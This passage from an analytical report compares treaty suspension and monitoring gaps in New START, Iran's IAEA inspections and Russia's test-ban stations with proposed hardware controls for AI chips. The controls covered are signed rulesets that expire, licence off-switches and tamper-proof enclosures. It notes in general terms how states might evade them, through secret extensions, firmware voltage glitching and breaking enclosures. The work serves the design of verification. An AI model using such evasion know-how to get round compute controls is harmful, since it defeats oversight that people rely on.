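New START offers some evidence for this worry. The exemption for individual sites was a small suspension clause, and Russia used it to exempt every site it had. A limit on how many sites a country could exempt at once, and for how long, would have made this much harder.

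A narrow clause might have helped most in August 2022. It could have let Russia refuse inspections for 60 days while it sorted out flights and visas, provided that it kept sending data and attending the commission. Russia could then have pressed its complaint lawfully, and any refusal after the 60 days would plainly have been a breach. The clause would probably have changed little in February 2023, when Russia wanted the United States to abandon Ukraine. By then Washington already considered Russia in breach, and saying so had not brought the inspectors back.

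A ban on suspension could also have backfired. If Russia had withdrawn in February 2023 instead, the treaty would have ended in May, and both countries would have been free of the limits almost three years sooner. The suspension was bad for verification, but withdrawal would have been worse. A short and narrow suspension clause would probably have limited the damage a little, while a broad one would have given Russia a better legal argument for doing what it did.

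A clause could also set out how the other side may respond to a suspension. The United States withheld its data within weeks of Russia's suspension of New START, whereas NATO members had waited almost four years after Russia suspended the conventional-forces treaty. Russia did not resume participation in either treaty. Withholding data stops the suspending state from receiving data without providing any, but these cases give little reason to expect that it will restore the checks.

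In an AI agreement, the permitted length of a pause would have to depend on the breakout time. If A needs 100 days for a forbidden run, a right to suspend the meters for that long would in effect be a right to leave. Even a 30-day limit would fail if A could use it several times in a row, so the clause would need to cap both each pause and the total over a year.

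## Iran since 2021: recordings withheld and inspectors kept out

Iran has restricted the IAEA's monitoring of its nuclear programme since February 2021 without leaving the NPT. At first it let the agency's cameras run but withheld the recordings. In June 2022 it removed cameras, and since Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025 it has kept inspectors away from most of what they used to check. Iran imposed these restrictions in steps, whereas Russia suspended New START in a single announcement. At first, Iran offered to reverse its steps in return for sanctions relief.

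### What the cameras were for

Two sets of rules governed the inspections. Iran's safeguards agreement with the IAEA, in force since 1974, covers its nuclear material and the plants that handle it. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran also applied the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places and information. The deal also let the IAEA put cameras in the workshops that make parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Ordinary accounting for nuclear material misses these workshops because they hold no uranium, but a state that wanted a secret enrichment plant would need centrifuges that nobody had counted.

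The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions. In December 2020, days after the assassination of a leading Iranian nuclear scientist, Iran's parliament passed a law requiring the government to end the extra access the deal gave inspectors unless sanctions relief arrived within about two months. The cut-off date was 23 February 2021.

### Recordings for sanctions relief

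Two days before the cut-off, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, negotiated an arrangement in Tehran that would last up to three months. The cameras would keep recording, but Iran would store the recordings and inspectors could not watch them. Iran's atomic energy organisation said it would hand over the recordings if the United States lifted its sanctions within the three months, and would otherwise delete them.

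Iran kept the cameras recording, which gave it something to trade. If it had switched them off, a gap in the agency's record would have opened at once, and no later deal could have closed it. Suppose a workshop made 500 centrifuge rotors in March. After a deal in May, inspectors could count them on the recordings, leaving no gap. Without a deal, Iran would delete the recordings and nobody outside the country would know the number. The United States therefore had a reason to settle before the deadline, and it had more to lose with each day of recording.

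Iran had good reasons to let the deadline slip, though. It could carry out its threat to delete the recordings only once, and afterwards it would have nothing left to offer. Deleting them would also destroy evidence that might clear Iran of making centrifuges in secret.

On 24 May 2021 Iran and the IAEA extended the arrangement by a month. The new deadline, 24 June, passed without a renewal. The speaker of Iran's parliament said the IAEA would never get the recordings, but the government said it had not decided whether to delete them. In September, when the cameras needed new memory cards, Grossi and Iran agreed, this time without a deadline, that inspectors could service the equipment and replace the cards. The full cards would stay in Iran, sealed by both sides.

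Each delay preserved the recordings, which was better for everyone than deletion. But the delays also made Iran's threat to delete them less believable, because Iran had let two deadlines pass without announcing any deletion.

A gap in coverage also made the recordings less valuable. In June 2021 saboteurs attacked a centrifuge workshop at Karaj, and Iran blamed Israel. The attack destroyed one of the IAEA's four cameras there and damaged another, and Iran never produced the destroyed camera's recording. Iran then kept the agency from installing new cameras until December, partly because it suspected that the saboteurs had used the old ones. Grossi called this suspicion absurd. The agency had no pictures of the workshop for about six months. Even if Iran had handed over every recording it held, inspectors would have had to take its word for what happened at Karaj in that time.

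Iran was withholding data to extract a concession, which is hostage-taking. It had accepted the cameras in exchange for sanctions relief, which the United States had stopped providing three years earlier. That is a fair defence of its conduct over the cameras, but Iran also stopped applying modified Code 3.1, which requires it to tell the IAEA about a new nuclear plant as soon as it decides to build one. The IAEA considers this rule part of the safeguards agreement, which the US withdrawal from the nuclear deal did not affect.

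The bargaining failed. Talks on reviving the deal stalled in 2022, the sanctions stayed in place, and the agency did not get its recordings.

### June 2022: the cameras come down

On 8 June 2022 the IAEA's board criticised Iran for failing to explain traces of uranium at places it had never declared. Iran responded by removing 27 of the agency's cameras, along with other monitoring equipment. This did more damage than withholding the recordings, because those cameras no longer recorded anything that Iran could later hand over.

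The IAEA (2025) says that Iran removed all the surveillance and monitoring equipment installed under the 2015 deal. The agency lost continuity of knowledge about the production and stocks of centrifuges, rotors and bellows (a flexible centrifuge part), and about heavy water and uranium ore concentrate. It does not expect to restore that knowledge.

If inspectors returned, they could count every centrifuge that Iran showed them. To know whether Iran had shown them all, they would need to compare their count with the number produced, and nobody outside Iran has watched production since early 2021. Iran could offer its own factory records, but inspectors would have no independent way to check them.

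Inspections under the older safeguards agreement continued, so the agency still measured the uranium at Iran's enrichment plants. By the spring of 2025 it knew a great deal about Iran's uranium but not much about its centrifuges.

In an AI agreement, if State A's meter readings were stored in its own data centre, A could threaten to delete them. The treaty could instead require the meters to send encrypted copies to State C immediately. But if A alone held the key, destroying it would have the same effect as deleting the readings. State C could hold a spare key and release it under agreed conditions, though A would then have to trust C not to use it early.

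### Bombing, a law and a brief return

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities. Israel attacked Iran the next day. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and the attacks on nuclear sites ended two days later. As in Iraq in 1998, inspections first stopped because of bombing. The agency halted them when the attacks began and decided by the end of the month to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety.

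On 2 July Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a law that formally suspended cooperation with the IAEA and required Iran's Supreme National Security Council to approve inspections. Analysts who spoke to TRT World saw this as a step short of leaving the NPT, and one called it a "softer version of withdrawal". Grossi responded that Iran was not allowed to suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

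On 9 September, in Cairo, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed on procedures for resuming inspections. According to World Nuclear News' *Iran, IAEA agree to resume cooperation*, Iran would follow its new internal procedures, but both sides' rights and duties would stay the same. In November, Grossi told the board that inspectors had visited many of the facilities that the attacks had not damaged (IAEA, 2025). They did not get into the bombed ones. Iran had also agreed to report on the damaged plants and the uranium in them, but did not.

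The Cairo agreement lasted ten weeks. During that time, France, Germany and Britain restored the UN sanctions through the snapback. On 20 November the board asked for regular reports on Iran's uranium, including its location, and Iran declared the agreement terminated the same day. In a later note, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian, Iran blamed the three countries' confrontational approach.

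### War in 2026 and the referral

In February 2026 the United States and Iran held indirect talks in Geneva, which Grossi attended to advise on verification. On 28 February, two days after the second round, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, hitting the sites of some nuclear facilities, and the IAEA once more stopped its work there. The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat.

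Inspectors returned only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant, where they worked from 1 to 3 June. On 17 June President Trump and Pezeshkian signed a memorandum on the terms of a final settlement. It left the fate of Iran's enriched uranium to a final agreement, and Iran might dilute the uranium on site under IAEA supervision. Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July, and Iran announced measures in return. This account comes from the IAEA's report of 13 November 2026, which Tabnak obtained and published in Persian.

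On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Twenty-three members voted in favour, and Russia, China and Niger voted against, according to Al-Ahed News' *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal*. Four Western governments said in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) that the agency's statute required the referral after the finding of June 2025, and that the board had delayed it for more than a year to give Iran time to cooperate.

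The delay gave Iran a chance to avoid the referral, but that was not much of a threat. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026), an AFP report on the Council's meeting of 27 October, calls the referral largely symbolic because China and Russia could veto any new sanctions. The snapback had already restored the earlier sanctions.

### The threat to leave the NPT

Some Iranian politicians want Iran to leave the NPT. In March 2026 lawmakers introduced a bill that would declare Iran's exit, repeal the law that carried out the 2015 deal and support nuclear cooperation with friendly countries. A spokesman for the parliament's foreign policy committee argues in Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT* that membership did not protect Iran from repeated attacks by nuclear powers. The bill's supporters cite Article X of the treaty, which gives members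 the right to withdraw.

After the referral, lawmakers submitted another bill and asked for the fastest procedure available, but the speaker had to approve the bill before parliament could debate it. The secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, Mohsen Rezaei, said that Iran still did not want nuclear weapons but that leaving the treaty remained a possible response to military and political threats. The Russian news site The Insider reported that on 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the body of clerics that chooses the supreme leader, urged the leadership to consider leaving.

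If Iran withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty now, inspectors would lose less access than they would have in 2024, when they regularly visited the enrichment plants. The IAEA would lose its visits to Bushehr, and other governments would find it harder to argue that Iran owed inspectors access to anything else. Iran would also be easier to accuse, because a notice of withdrawal would look like a decision to build a bomb even if it wasn't one. By staying in the treaty and closing most of its sites to inspectors, Iran gets much of the secrecy of withdrawal while still denying that it wants nuclear weapons.

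### What the agency knows and where it has been

*Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, an IAEA report from June 2026, gives the agency's last estimate of Iran's stockpile, which was 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025, including 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60%. The percentage is the share of uranium-235, the type that sustains a chain reaction. The 2015 deal allowed 3.67%, and weapons typically use about 90%. By the agency's usual measure, the 60% material would be enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

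The agency had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms of uranium. It estimated the other eight from Iran's information and the past operation of its plants. The total is therefore a good estimate of Iran's stock on the day the bombing began, but no one can tell from it what Iran has now. Some of the uranium may lie under rubble, and Iran may have moved some of it. The Insider reports that, under the agency's rules, inspectors should check such material every month.

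Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities and one smaller location in Tehran that the attacks of June 2025 did not affect. The table groups the 22 facilities by what happened to them that month and shows which ones inspectors have seen since.

| Facilities | Number | Visits since the June 2025 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged plants that had held nuclear material: three for enrichment at Natanz and Fordow, and four at Isfahan | 7 | None |
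| Unfinished reactor at Khondab, also damaged | 1 | None; the last visit was on 14 May 2025 |
| New enrichment plant at Isfahan | 1 | None; the agency has never visited it and doesn't know exactly where it is |
| Bushehr power plant, which counts as three facilities | 3 | Visits in June, September and October 2026 |
| Other undamaged facilities, including research reactors and laboratories | 10 | Many of the undamaged facilities by November 2025, but none in this group since the war began in February 2026 |

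Inspectors have visited only Bushehr since the war began in February 2026, but they visited other sites in late 2025. Some news reports omit those earlier visits and say that inspectors have visited only Bushehr since June 2025.

Bushehr is probably the least revealing site Iran could have opened. It runs on Russian fuel enriched to about 4.5%, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*, and nobody suspects that the missing 440.9 kilograms of uranium are there. The visits maintain some contact but reveal almost nothing about that uranium. Similarly, if State A let the verifier read the meters in one small data centre but not in its largest, the verifier could truthfully report that access had resumed, but State B would learn very little.

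### Iran's case

Iran argues that the attackers caused the loss of knowledge. Mehr News Agency's *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats* reports that Iran's ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, told the board in November 2026 that the agency was blaming "the victim rather than … the aggressors". He said Israel's attack on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 had led to nearly ten critical resolutions, and called the agency's response this time "deadly silence".

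He overstates the silence. On the day Israel attacked, Grossi told the board that nuclear facilities must never be attacked, and cited earlier resolutions that called such attacks a violation of the UN Charter. But neither Grossi nor the board condemned Israel or the United States by name. The United States and its allies also sponsored the resolutions against Iran, so Iran has some reason to feel the board treats the two sides differently.

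The second complaint is about safety. In March 2026 Najafi told the board that the bombed sites were contaminated, structurally damaged and still under threat, according to the Iranian news agency ILNA. The Western governments reply that the IAEA sees no technical or nuclear-safety reason to keep inspectors out. That answers the point about contamination, but the sites could still be bombed again. Inspectors left in 2025 because of that danger, although by late 2026 the agency was ready to send them back.

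Iran also fears that inspections would help its enemies choose targets. The history of UNSCOM makes this fear reasonable, whether or not the IAEA has leaked anything. The Insider reports that the United States has offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme, and Iran has asked the IAEA to keep its work confidential. The board wants to know where the surviving uranium is, but a report that revealed its location would also help the United States, which has repeatedly threatened to bomb Iran's nuclear facilities, to target it.

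Iran argues that the safeguards agreement has no rules for wartime and that its drafting history supports a right to suspend it. In February 2026 it told the agency that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Yet in November Najafi said that Iran had a right to suspend its safeguards duties and had not yet used it, according to Al-Ahed News' *Iran Rejects Unrestricted Nuclear Inspections Amid Attack Threats* (2026). Iran seems to distinguish between suspending cooperation, which it did by law in July 2025, and suspending the duties themselves, although the distinction makes no practical difference to an inspector who is refused entry.

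### The case for a continuing duty

The IAEA and the Western governments hold that the safeguards agreement still binds Iran in full. The agreement requires Iran to report losses of nuclear material without delay, to keep accounts of the material it has and to let inspectors check them. The agency accepts that the attacks created an unprecedented situation, and it negotiated special procedures in Cairo in response, but it says it could not change Iran's duties under the agreement.

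This is the stronger legal position because the agreement is between Iran and the IAEA, and the IAEA did not bomb Iran, so Iran can't easily claim that the other party broke it. The Vienna Convention lets a state suspend a treaty while the destruction of something indispensable makes the treaty temporarily impossible to carry out. That might excuse Iran from opening a collapsed tunnel, but not an undamaged laboratory in Tehran. Yet in the summer of 2026 Iran gave inspectors no access to the Tehran Research Reactor or the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratories, despite repeated notices of planned inspections.

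Iran's strongest point is that disclosing the uranium's location, as the law requires, could expose the uranium to attack. A sealed declaration might help a little. Iran could record now where each container is, give the IAEA a cryptographic commitment to that record, like the seals in Harack's scheme, and reveal the record once the threat had passed. Inspectors could then tell whether Iran had changed the record, though they would still have to check whether it was true.

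### Missing evidence is not proof of diversion

In its November 2026 report, the IAEA says it is "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material, as Hürriyet Daily News quotes it. Diversion means taking material out of peaceful use. The agency hasn't found that Iran diverted uranium, but it can't rule it out. Tabnak makes the same point in its introduction to the report.

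Evidence from outside is scarce and ambiguous. In February 2026 the agency saw regular vehicle traffic in satellite pictures of the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The vehicles could have been removing the uranium or reinforcing the entrance against another attack. In October Grossi said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild its damaged nuclear facilities, Asharq Al-Awsat reports. That makes a quick return to large-scale enrichment at those sites less likely, but it does not rule out a small plant elsewhere.

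The gap in recordings that began in 2021 makes the loss of inspections in 2025 more serious. To turn its 60% uranium into weapons material, Iran would need working centrifuges outside the plants that Israel and the United States bombed. If the IAEA had an unbroken record of centrifuge production, it could estimate how many might have survived. Iran withheld the recordings and removed the cameras in peacetime, when it may not have expected the production figures to become so important.

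Inspectors may still be able to partly close the gap in their knowledge of the uranium. If they found all the containers with their seals intact and the contents matched the old measurements, they could conclude that Iran had not diverted this stock. If they found only 400 kilograms, they would have to work out whether the missing 40.9 kilograms had been lost in the bombing or hidden. An AI verifier would have a harder problem after a gap. It could count A's chips again, but the chips would look the same whether they had sat idle or trained a forbidden model.

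The treaty could require an extra inspection within days of any such gap, so that B could respond without accusing A or starting its own run.

### After the November board meeting

The two sides were still far from agreement when the IAEA's board met in November 2026. On 3 November Iran wrote to the agency that it could not resume normal inspections while Trump was threatening further attacks, but said it remained committed to resuming them when conditions allowed. On 15 November Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war had permanently ended and the United States had met Iran's demands, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Najafi told the board that Iran would judge each inspection request separately, in light of the security situation.

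*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Grossi proposed gradual, technical steps towards the inspectors' return, and had told the Security Council in October that the Cairo agreement might be worth revisiting. Revisiting it seems the most practical option, because inspectors got back into many of the undamaged sites under it. But the agreement left the most important question, the location of the uranium enriched to 60%, to a report that Iran never sent.

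Iran's demands have also grown. In 2021 it wanted sanctions relief in exchange for recordings. By November 2026 it wanted a permanent end to a war before it would open the bombed sites. The first demand can fairly be called bargaining. The second also reflects a real fear of attack, and outsiders can't easily tell how much of it is bargaining and how much is fear.

### Russia's silent stations

Iran had to obstruct inspectors openly, by writing letters, passing a law and turning people away. A host state can cut off data from an automatic system much less visibly, as events in the network that monitors for nuclear tests showed in 2019.

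The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has never entered into force, but its organisation already has a network of some 300 monitoring stations around the world. Some detect tremors or sound in the air and sea, while others sample the air for radioactive particles. Host states operate the stations on their territory and the data go to a centre in Vienna, which shares them with the treaty's members, including rivals. This makes the network closer to a shared verifier than most arms-control arrangements are.

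On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a Russian military test site near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed at least five nuclear specialists. Radiation rose briefly in the nearby city of Severodvinsk. The United States later said the accident happened while Russia was recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile. On 10 August the radiation-monitoring stations at Dubna and Kirov, in western Russia, stopped sending data to Vienna. Two more Russian stations, at Bilibino and Zalesovo, stopped on 13 August.

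The Russian operators reported communication and network problems. Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister, said that the accident was not the test-ban organisation's business and that sending the data was voluntary. He had a point about the law, since the treaty was not in force. Around 20 August the organisation's head, Lassina Zerbo, reported that Dubna and Kirov were working again and were sending the missing data.

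Four failures within five days of a nuclear accident would be a remarkable coincidence. Russia may have wanted to hide which radioactive particles the explosion released, because they could reveal something about the missile's reactor. But the failures don't prove this, and nobody was accusing Russia of testing a bomb.

No one had to interfere with the centre in Vienna, which kept receiving data from the rest of the network. Other stations had detected the explosion through the ground and the air, so Russia could not have hidden that it happened. State A could likewise cut off its meters and claim a network fault, without any access to the machine in State C, but State B would have no other meters nearby to rely on. The treaty could therefore require A's meters to keep storing readings under seal whenever the connection failed, and to send them when it returned. If the connection failed for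 ten days and the stored readings for those days were also missing, a network fault would not explain the gap.

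## AI chips that stop when their licence expires

A state can unplug the meters in its data centre while its AI chips keep running. A proposal from 2025 would make this much harder by sealing the checking device in the same case as the chip. The rival states could also program the device to stop the chip when their rules expire.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report commissioned by the British government research funding agency ARIA, describes the device. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a small "guarantee processor", which could read everything going into and out of the chip. The guarantee processor would hold a secret key for signing statements about the chip's work, for example that a model took less computing than the cap allows. State B could check the signature without seeing State A's model or code.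 If someone tried to open the enclosure, sensors would trigger a circuit that wipes the key and could also ruin the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

### Proof or enforcement

A companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), compares two ways to build a treaty on these devices.

In a verification-only agreement, the devices prove what the chips have done but do not restrict them. A can refuse to supply the proof at any time, and its chips will keep running, so the agreement fails open. B would have to respond by other means, most likely by dropping its own limits.

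In a ruleset-based agreement, the guarantee processor also blocks any job that breaks a shared set of rules, such as a training run above the cap. A can't rewrite the rules alone, because the processor accepts only changes that carry the required signatures. If the rules expire and nobody renews them, the chips lock.

A could still leave a ruleset-based agreement by making AI chips without the device. This would take time, because no state has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips, and B could respond in the meantime. The delay would work like a notice period, but A could not use a legal argument to cut it to a day, as North Korea tried to do in 2003.

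### How the rules expire

The states or blocs whose signatures the chips require are called approvers. A signature here is a code that only the holder of a private key can produce, and the factory would build the matching public keys into each guarantee processor so that it can check the code. In the basic version of the scheme, renewal works as follows:

1. The approvers agree on a new version of the rules, and all of them sign it.
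2. Each data centre loads the new version onto its chips. An internet connection isn't necessary, because the signed file can travel by any route.
3. The new version specifies its own lifetime, for example three months, and a clock inside the enclosure counts it down.
4. If the time runs out before the chip has received another valid version, the chip locks.

Petrie and colleagues consider expiry the only reliable way to switch off a chip remotely. A chip's owner controls what reaches it and could block a message telling it to stop, but can't forge the signature on a new licence.

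A licence could expire after a set number of chip operating cycles instead of on a set date. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider this option but warn that an owner could then leave chips idle to save up permitted use for later. A clock that keeps real time would prevent this.

A chip can keep running under its old rules until they expire, so if rules last three months, A could complete 90 days of a 100-day run that the new rules forbid. A one-month lifetime would cut this to about 30 days, but would give every approver twelve chances a year, rather than four, to withhold its signature. Aarne and Petrie suggest starting with lifetimes of about a month, so that the approvers can fix early bugs quickly, and lengthening them once the software is stable.

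If an approver blocked the renewal of a chip ruleset, the chips themselves would stop working, whereas Russia's veto of the renewal of the UN panel on North Korea ended only the monitoring.

### When State A refuses to sign

Suppose State C, which until now has only hosted the neutral data centre, also buys AI chips and becomes an approver alongside A and B. Version 1 of the rules takes effect on 1 January and lasts 90 days. In March, A announces that it won't sign version 2 unless B lowers its tariffs. If B refuses, every chip under the agreement locks on 1 April.

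A's own chips lock too, so the threat is credible only if A can manage without them for longer than B can. Old chips might let it do so. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that chips made before the new hardware would keep working for years with few or no guarantees. If A had kept enough of these to run its banks and hospitals, it could afford to wait. The treaty should therefore count each side's older chips before the first set of rules can expire. (A would be in an even stronger position if it had secretly broken the locks on its own chips.)

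The timing of the refusal also matters. B would have almost three months to prepare if A announced it in early January, but no warning if A waited until 31 March. The approvers could avoid this by agreeing to sign each version a month before the old one expires. Petrie and colleagues suggest something similar for states that voluntarily bind their own chips for a fixed period. Each state would promise to renew early, so that the others would learn of a missed renewal before the old commitment ended.

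Aarne and Petrie's main remedy is to let some of the approvers extend the version already in force. An extension adds time but doesn't change the rules, so A would keep its veto over new ones. How well this works depends on how many signatures an extension needs.

| Signatures needed to extend | If only A refuses | Who can make the chips lock | Who can secretly keep the old rules |
|---|---|---|---|
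| All three | All the chips lock | Any one approver | No approver without the other two |
| Two | B and C can keep the chips running | Any two approvers | Any two approvers |
| One | B or C can keep the chips running | Only all three together | Any one approver |

If an extension also needs all three signatures, it doesn't solve the problem, because A can refuse to sign that too. Any approver can withhold its signature to demand concessions from the other two.

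If an extension needs two signatures, A can no longer lock the chips alone, but A and B could together refuse to sign until C made a concession. They might not even have to lock their own chips, because nothing in the basic scheme would stop them from signing an extension and loading it only in their own data centres. C's chips would then lock, at least until C obtained a copy of the file.

If one signature is enough, no approver can lock out another, since each can sign for itself. However, each can also keep the old rules while the others think it has accepted new ones.

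### The secret extension

Suppose an extension needs only one signature. On 1 March, researchers find that models well below the cap are dangerous, and all three states sign version 2, which lowers the cap. A also secretly signs an extension of version 1 until the end of June and loads it in one of its data centres. The chips there cannot detect that version 2 exists. A now has 122 days under the old cap, more than enough for its 100-day run.

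Aarne and Petrie suggest two defences. Each chip could prove which version it is running, and its guarantee processor could block a return to an earlier version after an update. B could then demand proof that all of A's chips were running the new version. But A might move some chips to a secret data centre and claim they had been lost in transit.

The other defence is to keep each approver's signing key inside its own guarantee processor, which would number every signature. The processor could then refuse to sign two versions whose lifetimes overlap, or at least leave a gap in the numbers that the other approvers would notice. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to future research.

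Until such a device exists, requiring two signatures seems the best choice for these three states, because any one of them would need an accomplice to cause a lockout or secretly extend a licence. This protection depends on C's independence. If C always sided with A, they could together do anything that A could do alone under a one-signature rule.

### Licences for individual chips

A ruleset is the same for every chip, so one state can't normally lock its rival's chips without locking its own. An operating licence applies to a particular chip, so whoever issues the licences can stop some chips without stopping others.

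*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that a national regulator or treaty body issue such licences, each good for a fixed amount of computation. Once a chip had used up its licence, it would shut down or slow severely until its owner obtained a new one. The proposal calls this a "pause button". If A controlled the button, it could pause B's chips and leave its own running, so A would lose much less by hostage-taking.

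*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes how a chip could enforce these licences with thousands of tiny circuits, called security blocks, spread across it. Each block would control an essential operation. It would generate a random number and send it to the authority, which would sign a licence for that number. The licence would add to the block's usage allowance, and each operation would subtract from it. When the allowance reached zero, the block would stop working. To use the chip without permission, a thief would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1% of a chip like Nvidia's H100.

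In this design the allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. This makes a stolen chip harder to misuse, but after a power cut B's chips would need new licences at once. A hostile authority could then stop the chips by refusing to issue new licences, without waiting for the old ones to expire. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand delivery as a backup, but this protects against a broken network connection, not a loss of power.

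Aarne and Petrie propose that a chip accept a licence from any one of several major states, so it would stop only if all of them refused to issue one. This would protect B if it were one of those states. But it would also let B license its own forbidden training run, unless the chip had separate rules that a licence could not override.

### A restricted mode instead of a lock

Instead of stopping completely, a chip whose rules have expired could fall back on a baseline ruleset, a permanent set of restrictions that still allows some uses. Petrie and colleagues suggest allowing any computation in a small group of chips with a slow connection to the outside, as well as specific jobs that the approvers have already signed as safe. Those jobs might include running an approved AI model or a common scientific simulation.

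This would make A's threat much weaker. On 1 April, B's hospitals could keep using their approved models, and only B's large training runs and other unapproved work would stop. Aarne and Petrie compare the baseline to a bill of rights and note that it might make extensions unnecessary.

But a baseline protects hospitals better than AI laboratories, so B might still lose a lot. If B led A in AI research, A could freeze that lead by refusing to renew the rules, and would lose little itself. Aarne and Petrie expect that major states would not accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

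The approvers would also find it hard to correct a mistake in the baseline. The baseline is meant to give owners something nobody can take away, so the approvers can't force them to install a repair. If researchers found a way to train a dangerous model on many small groups of chips, those groups would stay legal. An approved model could also turn out to be more dangerous than anyone realised when the approvers signed it. Setting the baseline low would reduce these risks, but Petrie and Aarne point out that a very low baseline is almost the same as none. They also consider the technology too difficult for early versions of the device.

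Another way to avoid a lock is to make rules that can only be loosened. The first version would be very strict and never expire, and owners would install an update only if it gave them more freedom. Nobody could extract concessions by threatening to let the rules lapse. However, an approver could still withhold its signature from a looser version, and the approvers could never tighten the rules after discovering a new danger. This scheme might work just after a serious AI accident, if states wanted to ban large training runs until they knew more. It would suit A and B poorly, because their cap may have to fall as algorithms improve.

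### The case for accepting vetoes

Aarne and Petrie also consider leaving the veto in place. Advanced AI could endanger everyone, so one could argue that its development should continue only while all the major states consent. A state that was falling behind could use its veto to demand stronger safety rules or a fairer share of the benefits.

They think this could work if the approvers separated research chips from chips for running finished models. The veto would cover the research chips, and the others would stay under a baseline that prevented anyone from using them for research.

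The argument for a veto is strongest for the largest training runs. Stopping one for a few months would cost money, while allowing one might do irreversible harm. But the chip stops whatever the approver's reason for refusing to sign, so a veto that lets state A block a dangerous run also lets it block a safe one until state B lowers its tariffs. The treaty could require A to give its reasons, but Article XV of the ABM Treaty required the same of a withdrawing state, and nobody had the authority to reject the reasons given.

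If A and B want a veto, they should at least limit it to new runs above the cap. A run that all the approvers had already signed could then finish, and a refusal would delay B's next project without destroying months of work on the current one.

### How close the hardware is

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways to govern AI through hardware and places enforcement built into the chip among the least mature. It cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and that enough of the new chips would take another four years to reach data centres.

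A weaker form of licence might be available sooner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that it may be possible to add licences to current chips by updating their firmware, the low-level software that controls a device. But an attacker with physical access to a chip can sometimes make it run altered firmware by disturbing its voltage at the right moment.

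The enclosure is another weak point. Petrie and Aarne write that governments can probably break into the best ones available today, though the cost per chip is hard to estimate. For a verification-only agreement, an enclosure that shows visible damage when broken may be enough, because inspectors could find the damage later. Enforcing rules requires an enclosure that disables the chip before an intruder can remove the lock, which is harder to build.

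Engineers have also left most of the political questions to others. Petrie treats the choice of authority as outside the scope of his design. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, assesses technical feasibility but not legal problems or objections about sovereignty.

### Would a state gain by breaking the agreement?

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask whether two rival states, A and B, would keep to an agreement or secretly break it. Living under the agreement is worth 1 to each state. Winning an AI race is worth 1.5, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If A breaks the agreement, B eventually finds out and the race resumes with A ahead.

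Suppose that A then has a 75% chance of winning, provided that the race doesn't end in catastrophe. If the risk of catastrophe is p, the expected value of defecting is:

1.5 × 0.75 × (1 − p) = 1.125 × (1 − p)

A gains by defecting only if this is more than 1, the value of staying in the agreement. That requires 1 − p to be greater than 1 ÷ 1.125, or about 0.89, so the risk of catastrophe, p, must be below about 11%.

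Aarne and Petrie's summary gives a 10% risk as enough to keep both sides in the agreement at these odds. At exactly 10%, however, defection is worth 1.0125, slightly more than staying in. Their appendix gives a more precise condition, that A's chance of winning must be below 74%. The appendix also misstates the risk above which the agreement is stable at any odds. It gives 1 divided by the value of winning, which would be 67% here, but their own formula gives 1 minus that figure, or 33%.

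The result is sensitive to the inputs. The table uses the same formula to show the risk of catastrophe below which defection pays.

| Value of winning | 50% chance of winning | 75% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Never pays | 11% | 26% |
| 2 | Never pays | 33% | 44% |
| 3 | 33% | 56% | 63% |

Aarne and Petrie set the value of winning at 1.5 as a compromise. A government that cared only about keeping what it has would put it near 1, while one that valued every extra piece of territory and wealth equally might put it between 2 and 10. To estimate the risk, they start from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. They argue that the risk from an uncontrolled race would be higher, partly because it could also lead to war.

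These are reasonable guesses, but the model depends on what each government believes. If A's leaders put the risk at 5% and B's at 20%, only A would gain by defecting. The less worried government therefore determines whether the agreement holds.

### Defeat is not the same as catastrophe

The model's most doubtful assumption is that losing the race is as bad as a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie concede that a state would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. If defeat is worth 0.5 instead of 0, A has less to fear from losing, so defection is A's better choice at any risk up to 20%, instead of up to 11%.

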